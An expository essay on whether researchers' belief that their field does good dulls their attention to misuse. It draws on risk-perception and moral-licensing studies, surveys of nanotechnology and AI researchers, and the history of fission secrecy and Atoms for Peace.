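# How Researchers' Belief That Their Field Does Good Affects Attention to Its Misuse

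## What does it mean for a field to see itself as a force for good?

Benevolent framing is a field's or a company's habitual description of its work as good for humanity. Nuclear scientists and politicians spoke of the peaceful atom, Google adopted the motto "Don't be evil", and a United Nations agency runs summits called "AI for Good". Psychologists, historians and sociologists have studied how such descriptions affect the people who work under them. Researchers who believe their field does good may stop looking for the harm it could do. They may also take the description seriously enough to protest when an employer falls short of it.

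In his 1953 address to the United Nations General Assembly, *Atoms for Peace*, President Eisenhower said that atomic energy could become "a great boon, for the benefit of all mankind" if governments could reverse the military build-up. In Google's 2004 *Founders' IPO Letter*, Larry Page and Sergey Brin told investors that the company would be better off in the long term by doing "good things for the world", even if it meant giving up some short-term gains. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for digital technologies, has held AI for Good summits since 2017, and AI for Good's *About us* page describes the mission as unlocking AI's "potential to serve humanity".

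These are different kinds of statement. Eisenhower attached a condition, and he had just told the delegates that the American stockpile had many times the explosive power of all the bombs and shells of the Second World War, so people can describe a field as beneficial while fully aware of its danger. Google's founders made a promise about their company's conduct, while the ITU describes a potential. Employees can point out that a company has broken a promise, but it is much harder to hold anyone to a statement about potential. Björn Ulvaeus of ABBA, who presides over an international confederation of authors' societies, came close to doing so when he told an AI for Good summit that its title contains the question "Good for whom?"

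Benevolent framing could plausibly change risk perception, which is how likely and how serious people judge a harm to be. It could also change publication norms, which are a field's written or unwritten rules about what to publish, delay, redact or withhold. It could affect whether researchers accept defence work, meaning research or services for armed forces or intelligence agencies.

### Misuse, and the dispute over defence work

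Misuse is harmful use of research or technology that the field says it did not intend, whoever commits it. A terrorist group might follow a published method for making a virus more dangerous. A government might buy face-recognition software to track dissidents, from a seller who could have refused the sale. A company might test its own product on people who never agreed to take part. Withholding a paper may hinder the terrorist group, but it does not stop a government that already has a contract for the software. A researcher who has thought hard about terrorists may never have thought about customers, so answers to a survey question about "misuse" in general can easily overstate how many kinds of misuse respondents have considered.

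Knowledge or technology is dual use when it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. In *When All Research Is Dual Use* (2022), an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, Sam Weiss Evans argues that all research is dual use, and that official lists of dangerous pathogens therefore cover only the threats officials already know about.

Researchers have long disagreed about whether defence work counts as misuse. In *Science and the Social Order*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1938) quoted a colleague, George Lundberg, who held in 1929 that a chemist inventing a high explosive should not be influenced by whether people will use it to blow up cathedrals or build tunnels. Merton contrasted this view with a movement among English scientists, twenty-two of whom wrote to *Nature* from Cambridge in 1936 urging a programme to dissociate science from warfare. He noted that American scientists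 were apathetic about the issue, and he did not know why.

Other scientists have counted military strength among the good things that science provides. *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (Gieryn, 1983) examines a 1982 report in which a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences opposed controls on scientific communication, partly because they would hamper American efforts to produce new military hardware. Someone who shares that view would see a weapons contract as part of the good that science does. A researcher who takes defence money may therefore have considered the military uses of her work and approved of them. Accepting defence work is, on its own, poor evidence that researchers' belief in their field's goodness has kept them from noticing its misuse.

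### The norms of science and the boundary around it

*The Normative Structure of Science* (Merton, 1942) describes four norms that scientists hold one another to. Universalism requires them to judge claims by the same criteria, whoever makes them. "Communism", which is not meant politically here, makes findings the common property of scientists. Disinterestedness restrains scientists from bending their work to private ends, and organised scepticism requires them to suspend judgement until the evidence is in.

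Merton called secrecy the antithesis of the norm of common ownership, and observed that scientists condemn the suppression of a discovery even when it serves no ulterior motive. His example was Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century chemist and physicist who left important discoveries unpublished. Aldous Huxley thought him "selfish and anti-social" for it. A biologist who withholds a dangerous method today therefore has to justify that choice to her colleagues, however good her reasons.

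Merton distinguished disinterestedness from altruism. He saw no satisfactory evidence that scientists have unusual moral integrity, and he attributed the rarity of fraud to scrutiny by fellow experts. Those experts check whether a result is true. None of Merton's four norms requires them to examine how it might be used, so a scientist can satisfy all four without considering misuse. However, organised scepticism also applies to the claim that one's own field does good.

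Gieryn studied how scientists describe science to outsiders. He used the term boundary-work for attributing selected characteristics to science to distinguish it from other activities, and the 1982 panel was a clear case. Reagan administration officials feared that the Soviet Union was building military strength on American research, and the Defense Department had just blocked about 150 of the 626 papers due at a meeting of optical engineers. The panel replied that university science produces basic knowledge and contributes very little to the leakage to the Soviets, which it blamed on equipment purchases, espionage and illegal trade. Yet it also told legislators that American technological leadership rests on basic science, and hinted that federal funding had been too low.

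The panel counted the technology that comes from science as part of science when it wanted support, and as separate when it wanted to avoid regulation. Gieryn declined to call this bad faith, because science is both pure and applied. A field can take credit for the good uses of its work and blame others for the bad ones without anyone lying, which makes the habit harder for people in the field to notice.

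Philosophers have a related notion, the value-free ideal, which is that social and moral values should stay out of the core of scientific reasoning. Heather Douglas, among its best-known critics, argued in *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists* (2003) against a companion belief that the search for knowledge excuses scientists from weighing the consequences of their work. The physicist Percy Bridgman had defended something like this belief in 1947, writing that man, in accepting the challenge of understanding nature, "can dare to accept no handicaps".

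Douglas contrasts scientists with defence lawyers. A defence lawyer may keep quiet about a client's past crimes because the court system gives other people the job of exposing them. Scientists have no one else to take on their moral responsibilities in this way. They make many important choices, such as how to characterise ambiguous data, deep in the work where outsiders don't see them. Overseers could take over the responsibility only if they had authority over every decision, which would end scientific autonomy. Douglas concludes that scientists must either accept the responsibility themselves or give up their autonomy. She rejects the view that knowledge is too valuable for moral limits, arguing that nobody would hand over their children for biochemical testing, however much science would learn from it.

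Douglas borrows two terms from the philosopher Joel Feinberg. A reckless person knowingly creates an unreasonable risk, while a negligent person creates one unknowingly but should have known. If believing that their field does good keeps scientists from noticing misuse, it should make them negligent. A scientist who saw the danger and went ahead may have been reckless or justified, but her self-image did not blind her to it. Douglas also describes scientists who did their duty. Hans Bethe checked before the first plutonium bomb test whether the explosion could set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere, and concerned biologists convened the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA. Both cases concerned accidents more than misuse, though, and someone who is alert to accidents can still fail to see misuse.

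### Four ways to miss misuse and one way to notice it

The simplest mechanism is what psychologists call the affect heuristic. People judge risk by their overall feeling about something, so what they like seems both more useful and less dangerous. Experiments can test this by telling people about a technology's benefits but not its risks, and seeing whether they then rate the risks lower. A correlation between high perceived benefit and low perceived risk would be much weaker evidence, since useful things may often be fairly safe. If researchers commonly rated their own field as both very promising and very dangerous, that would suggest the effect is weak among them.

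Moral licensing is behaving less carefully after doing something good or being credited with it. A scientist who has spent ten years on vaccine research might judge a risk correctly and still skim the safety form because she feels she has earned some leniency. A test of licensing therefore has to measure conduct while holding judged risk constant. If licensing occurs, researchers just reminded of the good they have done should check less thoroughly than colleagues given a neutral reminder. Checking more thoroughly, perhaps to live up to the reminder, would count against licensing.

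The presumption of benefit means that researchers and reviewers treat the benefits of research as given while requiring proof of its harms. This asymmetry can be built into a review procedure, even if nobody involved feels warmly about the field. A reviewer shows it by accepting "could lead to new therapies" without evidence while dismissing an equally distant harm as speculation. Scientists are certainly capable of foreseeing consequences, since, as Douglas points out, their work includes arguing for the relevance of their research. Evans sees the same asymmetry in American biosecurity policy, which concentrates oversight on research already known to be worrying and leaves little for everything else. He blames "the assumption that good intentions lead to good outcomes" but does not test this explanation against alternatives. If editors and funders demanded comparable evidence for benefits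 and harms, that would be evidence against the presumption, and the natural place to look for it is in the publication decisions of biologists and AI researchers.

Researchers may also attribute misuse to outsiders. This follows from Gieryn's account of boundary-work, in which a profession protects its autonomy by blaming outside scapegoats. Evans finds the pattern in the idea of "research security", which rests on the belief that science is largely good and that the task is to separate good actors from bad ones. US government guidance defines the term as protection against misappropriation, related breaches of research integrity and foreign interference. A harmful project that an American agency ordered and paid for would not obviously fall under any of these.

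If researchers blame outsiders for misuse, we should expect them to pay a great deal of attention to terrorists and rival states and very little to customers, funders or their own employers, rather than to ignore misuse altogether. Testing this requires recording whom papers name as the misuser, not just how often they mention misuse. Texts that treat the field's own sponsors as possible culprits would be evidence against this prediction.

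The fifth mechanism has the opposite effect, because an ideal that a field proclaims gives insiders a standard to protest by. Merton described this happening in the First World War, when ninety-three German scientists and scholars signed a nationalist manifesto and scientists on both sides began to disparage enemy research. Critics could call this bias a disgrace, when it might otherwise have passed for patriotism, only because everyone still accepted universalism as the standard. "Thus in the process of condemning their violation, the mores are reaffirmed", he wrote. Google's founders described "Don't be evil" to investors as "broadly shared within the company", and a year later Google's *2005 Founders' Letter* called it a "moral compass" for hard choices. Management had given the staff a standard to protest by, whether or not it expected them to use it.

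If protesters quoted the motto and executives felt obliged to answer in its terms, that would support the idea that a benevolent motto gives staff a standard to hold their firm to. The support would be weak if staff at firms without such a motto protested as often and won as much. Even a difference between the firms could be due to hiring. Google's 2004 letter also says that the chance to change the world attracts talented people to the company, so a firm with a benevolent motto may simply hire more idealists, who would object with or without it. Staff also can't apply the standard to a contract or experiment until they know about it, so the same motto could dull their attention for years and then supply the wording of a petition within a week of a leak.

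### Explanations that need no benevolent self-image

Researchers might neglect misuse for reasons unrelated to thinking well of their field, such as never having been taught to consider it. Evans retells the case of researchers at a US pharmaceutical company who had spent years on software that predicts toxicity. After an invitation to speak at a security conference, they reversed the search to look for more toxic molecules and in under six hours had 40,000 probably lethal candidates, including the nerve agent VX. "The thought had never previously struck us", they wrote, explaining that they had no training in considering misuse. Evans grants that they had every intention of doing good, so their good opinion of their work and their lack of training explain the neglect equally well. They began to consider misuse only after the invitation. If a course or briefing reliably has the same effect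 on researchers who go on thinking just as well of their field, then lack of training is probably the better explanation.

Career incentives may also explain why researchers pay little attention to misuse. Forge (2008), in *Outcomes of Scientific Research*, cites Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar's finding that laboratory scientists treat producing papers as their main objective, and he notes that a paper may also be a step towards a grant or a promotion. Time spent imagining misuse doesn't produce papers, grants or promotions. These incentives should reduce attention to misuse in every field that has them, including fields that don't see themselves as a force for good, so comparing fields with and without that belief would help to separate the two explanations.

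If funding explains the silence, researchers should be quiet about the harms their own sponsor might do but fairly willing to discuss the harms others might do. Researchers who assign misuse to outsiders would behave in much the same way, so the two explanations can be distinguished only when researchers change sponsors or have none. For example, if a physicist still sees no danger in her government's use of her work after the government has stopped paying for it, she isn't doing so to protect a grant.

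Another explanation is the division of labour. Forge observes that there is no "single-author technology", even though single-author papers still exist. Scientists, engineers, entrepreneurs, industrialists, and even soldiers and politicians all contribute to the final result, so each can reasonably think that someone else is responsible for the dangerous step. If this explanation is right, attention to misuse should rise as work gets closer to a product, whether or not the people involved believe their field does good.

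Researchers may also lack access to threat information. Intelligence agencies do not share everything they know about hostile programmes with university departments, and Evans adds that in emerging biotechnology even the authorities are unsure what the threats are. A scientist who has never heard of anyone who might plausibly misuse her field's work may simply be uninformed. If so, security briefings should change what she worries about, and her opinion of her field should make little difference.

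Another difficulty is that nearly all researchers may hold this belief. According to Science Norway's *Mapping social responsibility in science*, Cecilie Glerup, working with Maja Horst, analysed 263 journal articles in which scientists discuss their responsibilities, and found that the vast majority want their research to be useful to society. They disagree about who should decide what is useful, with some trusting researchers and others wanting politicians and organisations to have a say. Scientists who write articles about responsibility are not a random sample. But if most of their colleagues feel the same way, wanting to do good cannot explain why some of them attend to misuse and others do not. Researchers would have to compare strong versions of the belief with weak ones, or run an experiment that changes what people believe about a technology's benefits and measures how their judgement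 of its risks changes.

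## Does believing a technology is beneficial make people see less risk in it?

In laboratory experiments, believing a technology is beneficial modestly reduces the risk people see in it. Psychologists had long noticed that people who think a technology is useful also tend to think it is safe. Most people see vaccines and X-rays as high in benefit and low in risk, and smoking as the reverse. This pattern is odd, since societies tend to ban things that are both very dangerous and useless, so risk and benefit should rise together across technologies if they are related at all. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, attributed the pattern to the affect heuristic, in which one overall feeling about a technology shapes both judgements.

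### What people infer when they hear only about benefits

Finucane and colleagues tested this on just over 200 students at the University of Oregon. The students rated the benefits and risks of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales, read a short text about each technology, and then rated both again. Each student read only that the benefits were high, that the benefits were low, that the risks were high, or that the risks were low. The high-benefit text on nuclear power described an almost unlimited supply of electricity that did not depend on imported oil. It did not mention safety, and the instructions told students that the technologies also had risks, which the texts would not cover.

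On average, students who read that a technology's benefits were high lowered their rating of its risk, which they would have had no reason to do if they judged risk and benefit separately. Reading about risk also changed ratings of benefit. After students read a text about nuclear power's good safety record, their average risk rating fell from 7.48 to 6.61 and their average benefit rating rose from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text contained no argument for the benefits. Individual students' ratings were less consistent than the averages. The texts moved the rating they addressed in the intended direction only about half the time. In those cases, the other rating moved as predicted 45% of the time, stayed the same 31% of the time and moved in the opposite direction 23% of the time.

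Finucane and colleagues also tested time pressure, because they expected people in a hurry to rely more on feeling. They had 54 psychology students in Western Australia rate the risks and benefits of 23 items, from bicycles to pesticides. About half the students had roughly five seconds for each rating, and the rest had as long as they liked. For each item, the researchers correlated risk ratings with benefit ratings across students, where −1 would mean a perfect inverse relationship and 0 no relationship. The average correlation was −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it. When they compared items within each student's ratings, the difference was smaller (−0.45 against −0.33) and borderline significant. A scientist has years to think about her field, so she is closer to the unhurried students, though a reviewer reading the ethics section of a grant proposal late in the evening may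 be closer to the hurried ones.

In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (2022), Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated the experiment with the texts on 1,552 people in the United States and Britain and reproduced most of the result. They had registered their methods and analysis in advance.

| What participants read | Rating the text did not address | Average change, on a ten-point scale |
|---|---|---|
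| Benefits are high | Risk | −0.62 |
| Benefits are low | Risk | −0.14 |
| Risks are high | Benefit | −1.01 |
| Risks are low | Benefit | +0.74 |

Presenting a field as doing good most resembles the high-benefit text, which lowered judged risk by about six-tenths of a point. The low-benefit text should have raised judged risk but instead lowered it very slightly. Describing a technology as less beneficial therefore looks like a poor way to get people to notice its risks.

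Efendic and colleagues also reported the effect as a correlation, −0.87 in the American sample and −0.84 in the British one, compared with about −0.75 in the original study. These figures overstate the effect because each is calculated from twelve average results, one for each combination of three technologies and four kinds of text. Averages correlate far more strongly than individual people's responses do.

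It is also unclear whether feelings cause this effect. Efendic and colleagues point out that neither experiment shows that they do, and that participants may simply take "risky" to mean bad and "beneficial" to mean good. A more serious limitation for the question of misuse is that participants gave a single rating for all kinds of risk. A student who lowered her rating for nuclear power could have been thinking of meltdowns, waste or bombs. Of the four texts on nuclear power, only the high-risk one mentioned weapons, in a line about plutonium from nuclear waste. The experiments are good evidence that praise for a technology lowers risk perception in general, but they don't show whether it lowers concern about misuse more or less than concern about other risks.

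### Whether doing good makes people careless

Moral licensing concerns conduct more than judgement. In *Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice*, Monin and Miller (2001) had 132 Princeton undergraduates choose one of five applicants for a job at a consulting firm. The strongest applicant was a white man in one version and a white woman or a Black man in the others, and over 83% of the students chose that person. The students then judged whether one group was better suited to a different job, either selling cement to building contractors or serving in a police force with racist officers. They answered on a seven-point scale where 4 meant no preference. Students who had first had the chance to pick the woman or the Black man leaned further towards a man or a white officer, averaging 4.8 against 4.4 for students whose strongest applicant was a white man.

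Monin and Miller also ran a smaller experiment that is more relevant to scientists' self-image. Some students made their second choice for a new experimenter, who apparently knew nothing about their first. They favoured a white officer about as much as students who had the same experimenter throughout (4.8 and 4.9, compared with 4.2 for students without the credential). Monin and Miller concluded that a good deed partly reassures people about themselves, as well as protecting their reputation. Something like this must be true if scientists' private belief in their own good work makes them careless. But the experiment had only 30 participants, about ten per group.

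Later research has weakened the case for moral licensing. *A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg, 2015) pooled 91 studies with 7,397 participants and estimated an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations. The effect was larger in published studies than in unpublished ones, which suggests that some studies that failed to find it were never published.

Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Licensing*, drew studies at random from the literature and repeated them online with two and a half times as many participants. About three-quarters of the original findings had shown licensing. When retested, two of the 25 findings showed it, one only marginally. Five showed the opposite, moral consistency, in which people who have behaved well go on behaving well, and eighteen showed neither. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Licensing via Credentials*,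 repeated the Princeton hiring experiment with 932 Americans and found almost no effect for ethnicity and a reversed effect for gender. However, Donnelly and colleagues note that Many Labs 3, an earlier replication project, did reproduce a Monin and Miller result, though with a smaller effect.

*Observation moderates the moral licensing effect* (Rotella, Jung and colleagues, 2025) may explain why the results conflict. It analysed 115 experiments and corrected for publication bias. Licensing was substantial when someone was observing the participants (0.51 standard deviations) and absent when nobody was (−0.01). Online participants mostly work unobserved, so online replications would tend to fail. If this holds outside the laboratory, a scientist alone in her office is unlikely to skim a safety form because of her past good work. It is more plausible that a celebrated vaccine researcher would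 be less careful about safety in front of a committee that knows her record.

### An employer's charity and its workers' honesty

John List and Fatemeh Momeni of the University of Chicago looked for licensing among people who thought they were just doing a job. According to Chicago Booth's *Why Corporate Social Responsibility Can Backfire*, they hired workers online to transcribe images and paid part of the wage in advance. A worker could easily take the money and leave, or report a legible image as unreadable. Some workers learned that the firm would donate to UNICEF's education work, and some of these were told that the donation was on the workers' behalf.

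*When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires* reports that, among more than 1,500 workers, the charity message increased the number who shirked by 24% in relative terms. If 20 workers in 100 would have shirked anyway, about 25 would have done so after the message. In the working-paper figures that Chicago Booth reports, the rise was 20% overall and 30% when the donation was made on the workers' behalf. The larger rise fits licensing, since those workers had been given some of the credit. Workers may instead have felt less guilty about cheating a firm that could afford to give money away, but that would not explain why the rise was larger when they shared the credit.

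List and Momeni also took part of some workers' wages and gave it to charity. Cheating rose by 25% when they took 5% of the wage and by 53% when they took 29%. Those workers had lost money, so they may have cheated out of resentment rather than because of licensing.

Another experiment, by Daniel Hedblom, Brent Hickman and List, points the other way. They set up a data-collection company and told some job-seekers that the work would benefit underprivileged children. Interest in the job rose by 26%, and the people who took it after hearing this worked faster and for longer hours. The good came from the work itself, whereas the transcribers' employer made a separate donation. A researcher who believes her experiments will cure disease is more like the data-entry worker. Part of the difference may come from who applied, a difficulty that also arises with idealists who join a firm because of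 its motto. Neither experiment measured attention to misuse. The transcribers cheated their employer and the data-entry workers put in more effort, but nobody asked either group to consider who else might be harmed.

### How researchers rate themselves and their fields

For *Bounded research ethicality*, Lindkvist, Koppel and Tinghög (2024) invited every researcher and doctoral student at Sweden's state-funded universities to take a survey, and 11,050, about a third, replied. Respondents read eight rules of good research practice and rated how closely they followed them compared with other researchers in their field. About 55% rated themselves equal to their colleagues, 44% better and fewer than 1% worse. Respondents then compared researchers in their field with those in other fields. Here, 63% saw no difference, 29% thought their own field better and 8% thought it worse.

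A group can have 44% of its members above average, particularly if a few serious offenders pull the average down, but it is much less plausible that almost none are below it. Lindkvist and colleagues conclude that researchers on average hold inflated beliefs about their own ethics and their field's. They acknowledge that less scrupulous researchers may have declined to answer, and that this type of question tends to produce flattering comparisons. Medical researchers rated both themselves and their field most highly, which would fit a profession with a strong sense of doing good, though the survey had no questions about that sense.

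The ratings measure only how highly researchers think of their own research conduct. Most of the eight rules concern things like telling the truth about one's work, disclosing commercial interests and keeping good records. One requires researchers to try to do their research without harming people, animals or the environment, but none covers what a government or a criminal might later do with the results. A chemist could follow all eight while developing a nerve agent, as long as the research itself did no harm. A virologist who considers her field more scrupulous than any other may still worry often about bioterrorism.

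Lindkvist and colleagues speculate that self-regard could affect attention, because researchers who think they are more ethical than others may treat guidelines as meant for someone else. Their survey did not test this. It did find that researchers who rated themselves highly were only slightly more likely to rate their field highly (a correlation of 0.14). Pride in oneself and pride in one's field are therefore largely separate, and benevolent framing has more to do with the field.

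### Experts and the public

If believing a technology is beneficial makes people see less risk in it, researchers should see less risk in their own technology than other people do. Earlier surveys mostly found this for nuclear energy and food biotechnology. The results were mixed for nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of billionths of a metre. In *Scientists worry about some risks more than the public*, Scheufele, Corley and colleagues (2007) asked 1,015 American adults and 363 of the most cited nanotechnology researchers identically worded questions. The researchers expected more benefits than the public did, but they also worried more about pollution and new health problems. The public worried more about loss of privacy, use by terrorists, an arms race, lost jobs and self-replicating robots.

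The researchers were more worried than the public about nanotechnology's physical side effects and less worried about what people might do with it. A general good feeling about the technology should have made them less worried about every risk on the list. Their answers are close to what we would expect if scientists can think well of their field and watch closely for accidents, yet give little thought to misuse. The researchers were also more hopeful than the public about nanotechnology's contribution to national defence. Some may have counted military uses as benefits, in which case those uses would have added little to their concern about an arms race.

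Scheufele and colleagues explain the health and pollution worries differently. Scientists and policymakers had been debating the toxicity of nanomaterials, and American regulators had held public hearings on it, while the mass media had paid it little attention. If this explanation is right, researchers worry about what their colleagues and regulators discuss, and a comparable debate about surveillance might have made them worry about privacy too. The researchers may also have known that tiny spying devices and self-replicating robots were a long way off. According to a summary by the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a US government programme, only about one in ten members of the public and one in twenty researchers considered "nanobots" a risk.

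AI experts are much more enthusiastic about their technology than the public is. Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed both groups in the United States, with samples of 5,410 adults and 1,013 experts according to eWeek. It found that 47% of the experts and 11% of the public were more excited than concerned about the growing use of AI in daily life. *AI experts are optimistic, but Americans are wary, Pew survey shows* (2025) reports that 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. But the experts' optimism had not made them relaxed about oversight, since they, like the public, worried that regulation would fall short.

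A University College London team surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., *What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026) in summer 2024 (the team's earlier report, *Visions, values, voices*, 2025). According to figures in Tech Brew (2025), 54% of the researchers said AI has more benefits than risks, 33% said the two are roughly equal and 9% said the risks are greater. Yet 77% named misinformation as a concern, 65% the use of personal data without consent and 59% an increase in cybercrime.

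These answers suggest that optimistic researchers still see some risk of misuse. Their worries were not confined to outsiders, because although misinformation and cybercrime are mostly other people's uses of AI, developers themselves may use personal data without consent. But a researcher can easily agree that misinformation is a problem without having considered how someone might misuse the system she is building, or being willing to change it to prevent that.

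The question about balance is also a poor test of the affect heuristic, because respondents have to weigh benefits against risks before they answer. The 33% who called them roughly equal may include people who think both are enormous and people who think both are trivial. The answers are also from 2024, which is already old for AI. More recently, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* summarized its respondents' view as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

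### From individual judgements to whole fields

The gap between experts and the public could have several causes. People who think AI is beneficial and fairly safe are more likely to go into the field. Experts also know more about the technology, and many of them earn their living from it. A survey taken at one time cannot separate these causes from the effect of benevolent framing. The experiments with texts can, because participants were randomly assigned what to read, but those participants were students and online volunteers who gave their ratings minutes after reading a paragraph or two. A scientist may hear for thirty years that her field saves lives, and the effect might build up over that time, or she might stop noticing the message.

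Researchers could test this more directly by reminding a random half of a group of scientists of the good their field has done, then asking all of them to list the ways someone could misuse their current project and who might do it. If the scientists who got the reminder wrote shorter lists, that would be much better evidence than anything above. Surveys that ask life scientists about misuse come closer to this experiment, but they do not vary what the scientists believe.

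Even with a result like that, we would not know how a whole field behaves, because a field's attention to risk is not the average of its members' attention. A handful of worried biologists was enough to bring about the Asilomar conference, whatever most of their colleagues thought. A field can also miss a serious risk when each person's bias is small. Suppose an author, two reviewers, a funder and an editor each see slightly less risk than they should. If their errors were independent, one of them would probably catch what the others missed. But if they share a bias because they have absorbed the same view of their field, a dangerous project could pass every stage of review without anyone raising the risk.

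## How did the idea of the peaceful atom affect attention to nuclear weapons?

American and Soviet officials used the idea of the peaceful atom to turn public attention away from their nuclear weapons, and governments that wanted a bomb could cite it when they asked for reactors. But nuclear physics is a poor example of a field that failed to notice what its work could do. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard was warning colleagues about atomic explosives by the mid-1930s, before anyone knew how to make one, and the people who promoted the peaceful atom after 1945 all knew about Hiroshima.

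### Physicists who tried to keep fission secret

In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Weart reconstructed Szilard's campaign from letters and interviews. Szilard had escaped Nazi persecution and reached England in 1933. There he realised that if a neutron could make an atom release two more, the process might sustain itself as a chain reaction. He patented the idea, persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret, and in 1935 proposed that physicists in a few countries share dangerous results only with one another. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction was unworkable, which it was at the time, and suspected that he wanted money. They also found secrecy alien to science, as we would expect from Merton's norm of common ownership.

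In January 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, learned that researchers in Europe had split the uranium atom. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on fission secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Fermi had seen the danger, and by one account he had roughly calculated the size of the hole that a kilogram of exploding uranium would make in Manhattan. But he soon concluded that a chain reaction was unlikely. Szilard recalled that both of them wanted to be conservative, which Fermi took to mean playing down the possibility and Szilard took to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

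By mid-March both men had found that fission releases neutrons, and German troops had occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia. Fermi reluctantly went along with the majority and asked the *Physical Review* to hold the Columbia papers. Szilard and his friends then cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Manuscripts would circulate among cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Two prominent British physicists supported the plan, Niels Bohr agreed to it despite his doubts, and a rival group in Washington promised to cooperate.

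Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused to withhold its results. On 22 April *Nature* published the team's estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility, and scientists in Germany wrote to their government about it. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists. His team also expected competitors to publish first, which might have lost them the money to develop nuclear energy, and they doubted that anyone could keep the manuscripts from Germany. Szilard's first letter had not helped. In *The Intellectual Migration* he remembered it as a call not to publish if fission released neutrons. In Weart's account it was much more tentative and mentioned a cable that might follow, but no cable came for weeks.

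The French team also expected industrial power well before any weapon. No one else in the episode came as close to letting hopes for a technology obscure its danger. But the expectation was a technical judgement, and it was correct for the bombs physicists then imagined, which would have used tons of natural uranium. Competition and the norm of openness explain the refusal at least as well as this expectation does.

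Szilard had more success in keeping fission research secret in 1940. He withheld his own paper on how to build a reactor and persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay one that pointed the way to plutonium. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons and would therefore suit a reactor, but George Pegram, the physicist who oversaw the Columbia group, eventually asked Fermi to keep it secret. German scientists got the same measurement wrong, gave up on carbon, and never obtained enough of the rare deuterium they tried to use instead. In June 1940, two Berkeley physicists published the first step towards plutonium without seeing its connection to fission. Amid the protests that followed, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin organised a committee to review fission papers before publication. Within weeks, and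 without government involvement, the committee was holding back the sensitive ones.

The US government's 1945 history of the bomb project, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, attributes these early efforts largely to a small group of foreign-born physicists. It says their American-born colleagues were so unused to military applications that they "hardly realized what needed to be done". That sounds more like inexperience than a high opinion of physics. But fleeing a dictatorship did not always make a physicist favour secrecy. Fermi had left Fascist Italy only weeks before he turned Szilard down.

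### The peaceful atom before Eisenhower

American officials began promoting the peaceful atom soon after World War II. Krige's *Atoms for Peace, Scientific Internationalism and Scientific Intelligence* starts with radioisotopes, radioactive forms of elements that researchers use as tracers and doctors use in treatment. In September 1947 President Truman announced that the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons and nuclear research, would supply 28 of them to scientists abroad. The Commission made them in reactors left over from the bomb project.

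Lewis Strauss, one of the five commissioners, objected. He was deeply concerned about sending Norway a single millicurie of radioactive iron, because the request came from a military laboratory and one of the researchers might be a Communist. The other four wanted to go ahead with conditions. Recipients had to report on their work every six months and let qualified scientists of any nationality visit, which would allow Americans to check their work. If anything, the Commission paid more attention to misuse than such tiny quantities deserved.

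Many European scientists found these fears absurd. Their laboratories were in ruins, and they saw the atom as a symbol of modernity and a route to energy independence. Krige contrasts this with the United States, where the atom's military uses overshadowed its peaceful ones. The Europeans appear to have been sincere, and they were probably right about isotopes.

American officials also had less idealistic reasons to talk about peaceful uses. *The Wretched Atom* (Hamblin, 2023) argues that the promise of atomic abundance "started out as a powerful propaganda tool" and that governments around the world then adopted it for their own purposes, sometimes to hide bomb programmes. The book's chapter *A Thousand Years into One* traces the origins of Atoms for Peace to Democrats who called for a global atomic Marshall Plan shortly after Truman announced that he would pursue the hydrogen bomb. On this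 account, politicians talked most about peaceful uses when they had a new weapon to justify.

According to a review in E-IR, an online publication on international relations, Hamblin also finds that the United States steered India, Brazil and Argentina towards isotopes for farming and medicine, partly to discourage them from competing for uranium. Yet when American government scientists used radiation to alter plants, they found no significant difference between atomic sources and ordinary X-rays. Officials who kept promising agricultural abundance from the atom were assuming a benefit their own experts had not found.

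### What Atoms for Peace did

Eisenhower's 1953 speech proposed an international agency that would hold uranium from the major powers and distribute it for peaceful purposes. Congress relaxed the secrecy laws the following year. By February 1956 officials had reviewed 25,000 technical reports, fully declassified about a third and opened roughly another quarter to engineers with limited clearance. From June 1955 the United States also signed agreements to help other countries build research reactors, and there were 39 by 1961. The agreements typically offered up to six kilograms at a time of uranium enriched to 20%, well below the level normally used in weapons.

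In August 1955, more than 1,400 delegates from 73 countries attended a United Nations conference in Geneva on peaceful uses of atomic energy. The Americans flew in a working reactor and let technically qualified visitors operate it, to show how simple and safe it was. Switzerland bought the reactor afterwards for $180,000.

While the United States promoted the peaceful atom, its stockpile grew from 841 nuclear weapons in 1952 to 18,638 in 1960. Eisenhower's aides had suggested donating an amount of nuclear material that the United States could easily spare but the Soviet Union would struggle to match. Krige concludes that the Atoms for Peace programme was partly meant to distract attention from the build-up. He also cites public horror at the Bravo hydrogen bomb test, whose fallout hit a Japanese fishing boat, as a reason for Eisenhower's speech launching the programme. He dates the test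 to 1953, but it took place in March 1954, after the speech, so it can only have made an existing campaign more urgent.

*'Atoms for Peace' Was Never All That Peaceful* (Song, 2023) quotes a Pentagon official who predicted in 1953 that people would accept the bomb "far more readily" if atomic energy also had constructive uses. He was relying on what psychologists decades later named the affect heuristic. It is less clear that the Atoms for Peace campaign worked as he hoped. American officials reported that the Japanese public had come to accept peaceful uses of atomic energy by early 1956, but they were judging their own campaign, and people who accepted nuclear power could still have opposed the bomb.

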